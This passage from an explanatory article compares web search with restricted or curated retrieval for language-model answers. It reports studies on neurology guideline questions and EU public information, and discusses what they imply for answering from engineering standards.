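Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models with strong knowledge and modestly helps weaker ones. They call the experiment preliminary, and the evidence for this explanation is weak. GPT-5.2's apparent gain is based on 32 questions and could be due to chance. After a standard correction for testing four models, only Gemini 3 Pro's loss remains statistically significant. Sonnet also did not seem to have strong knowledge for search to disrupt. In the study's larger test without search, its median percentage error was 80%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro.

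Another possible explanation is the choice of questions. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and chose statistics that did not appear in published sources. A search could at best find figures for a similar group or a different definition, and a model that relied on those figures would do worse, as the chatbots did with on-topic news sources. An engineer would face the same risk when estimating a quantity that nobody has published, such as the failure rate of one type of pump under unusual conditions.

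### Restricting search to trusted sites

One remedy is to restrict the search to sites known to be reliable, which should raise q in the formula. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck et al., 2025) tested this on 130 neurology questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Three models from the search company Perplexity answered each question four times using the open web and four times using only the academy's website and its journals' site. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which model or setting had produced them.

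| Perplexity model | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, about 18 points, and the others gained about 8. When Sonar searched the open web, citing at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site, halved its odds of a higher rating. Source type made no significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, perhaps because it was better at evaluating sources.

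The restriction was less effective against the worst errors. It reduced the share of wrong answers by about a third for Sonar but barely changed it for the two stronger models. Those models improved mainly on answers that the neurologists would otherwise have rated "inaccurate", which meant incomplete or slightly misleading. Reducing such answers is still useful, because an incomplete answer about a standard may omit the exception that applies.

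The test also favoured the restricted search, because the questions came from guidelines published on the two permitted sites. Masanneck and colleagues argue that the quality of the sources mattered more than the particular sites. They point to OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that draws only on professional literature and got 82.5% right. But Sonar-Reasoning-Pro did almost as well on the open web, with 81.2%, and much better on the two sites, with 89.0%. The systems use different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain came from limiting the search to the sites that contained the answers.

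Restricting the sources can also leave questions unanswered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared open web search with a store of about 670 expert-written articles on the European Union. Experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-based answers they reviewed, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the store's articles far less often, and only because the articles were out of date, as nobody had updated the store since 2013. But the store often lacked the information needed, and then the model declined to answer.

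A developer also has to enforce the restriction to trusted sites. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted sites in the model's instructions, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. Perplexity's setting instead removes all other sites from the search.

All of this evidence comes from medicine and public information. The neurology result would apply to engineering only if the permitted sites contained the full text of the rules in a form that the search engine can index and the model can open. That is possible for rules that are free to read, such as OSHA regulations. The system would also need to identify the edition in force, because a site filter accepts every edition on a permitted site.

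The publisher of a paid standard may put only a catalogue page online, and a table of limits from the standard may have no reliable copy elsewhere on the open web. News is easier to find because many outlets report the same facts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the news test, probably partly because of publishers' restrictions on AI companies, but it still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. A company that relies on paid standards would need a licence that lets it put the text in its own document store.
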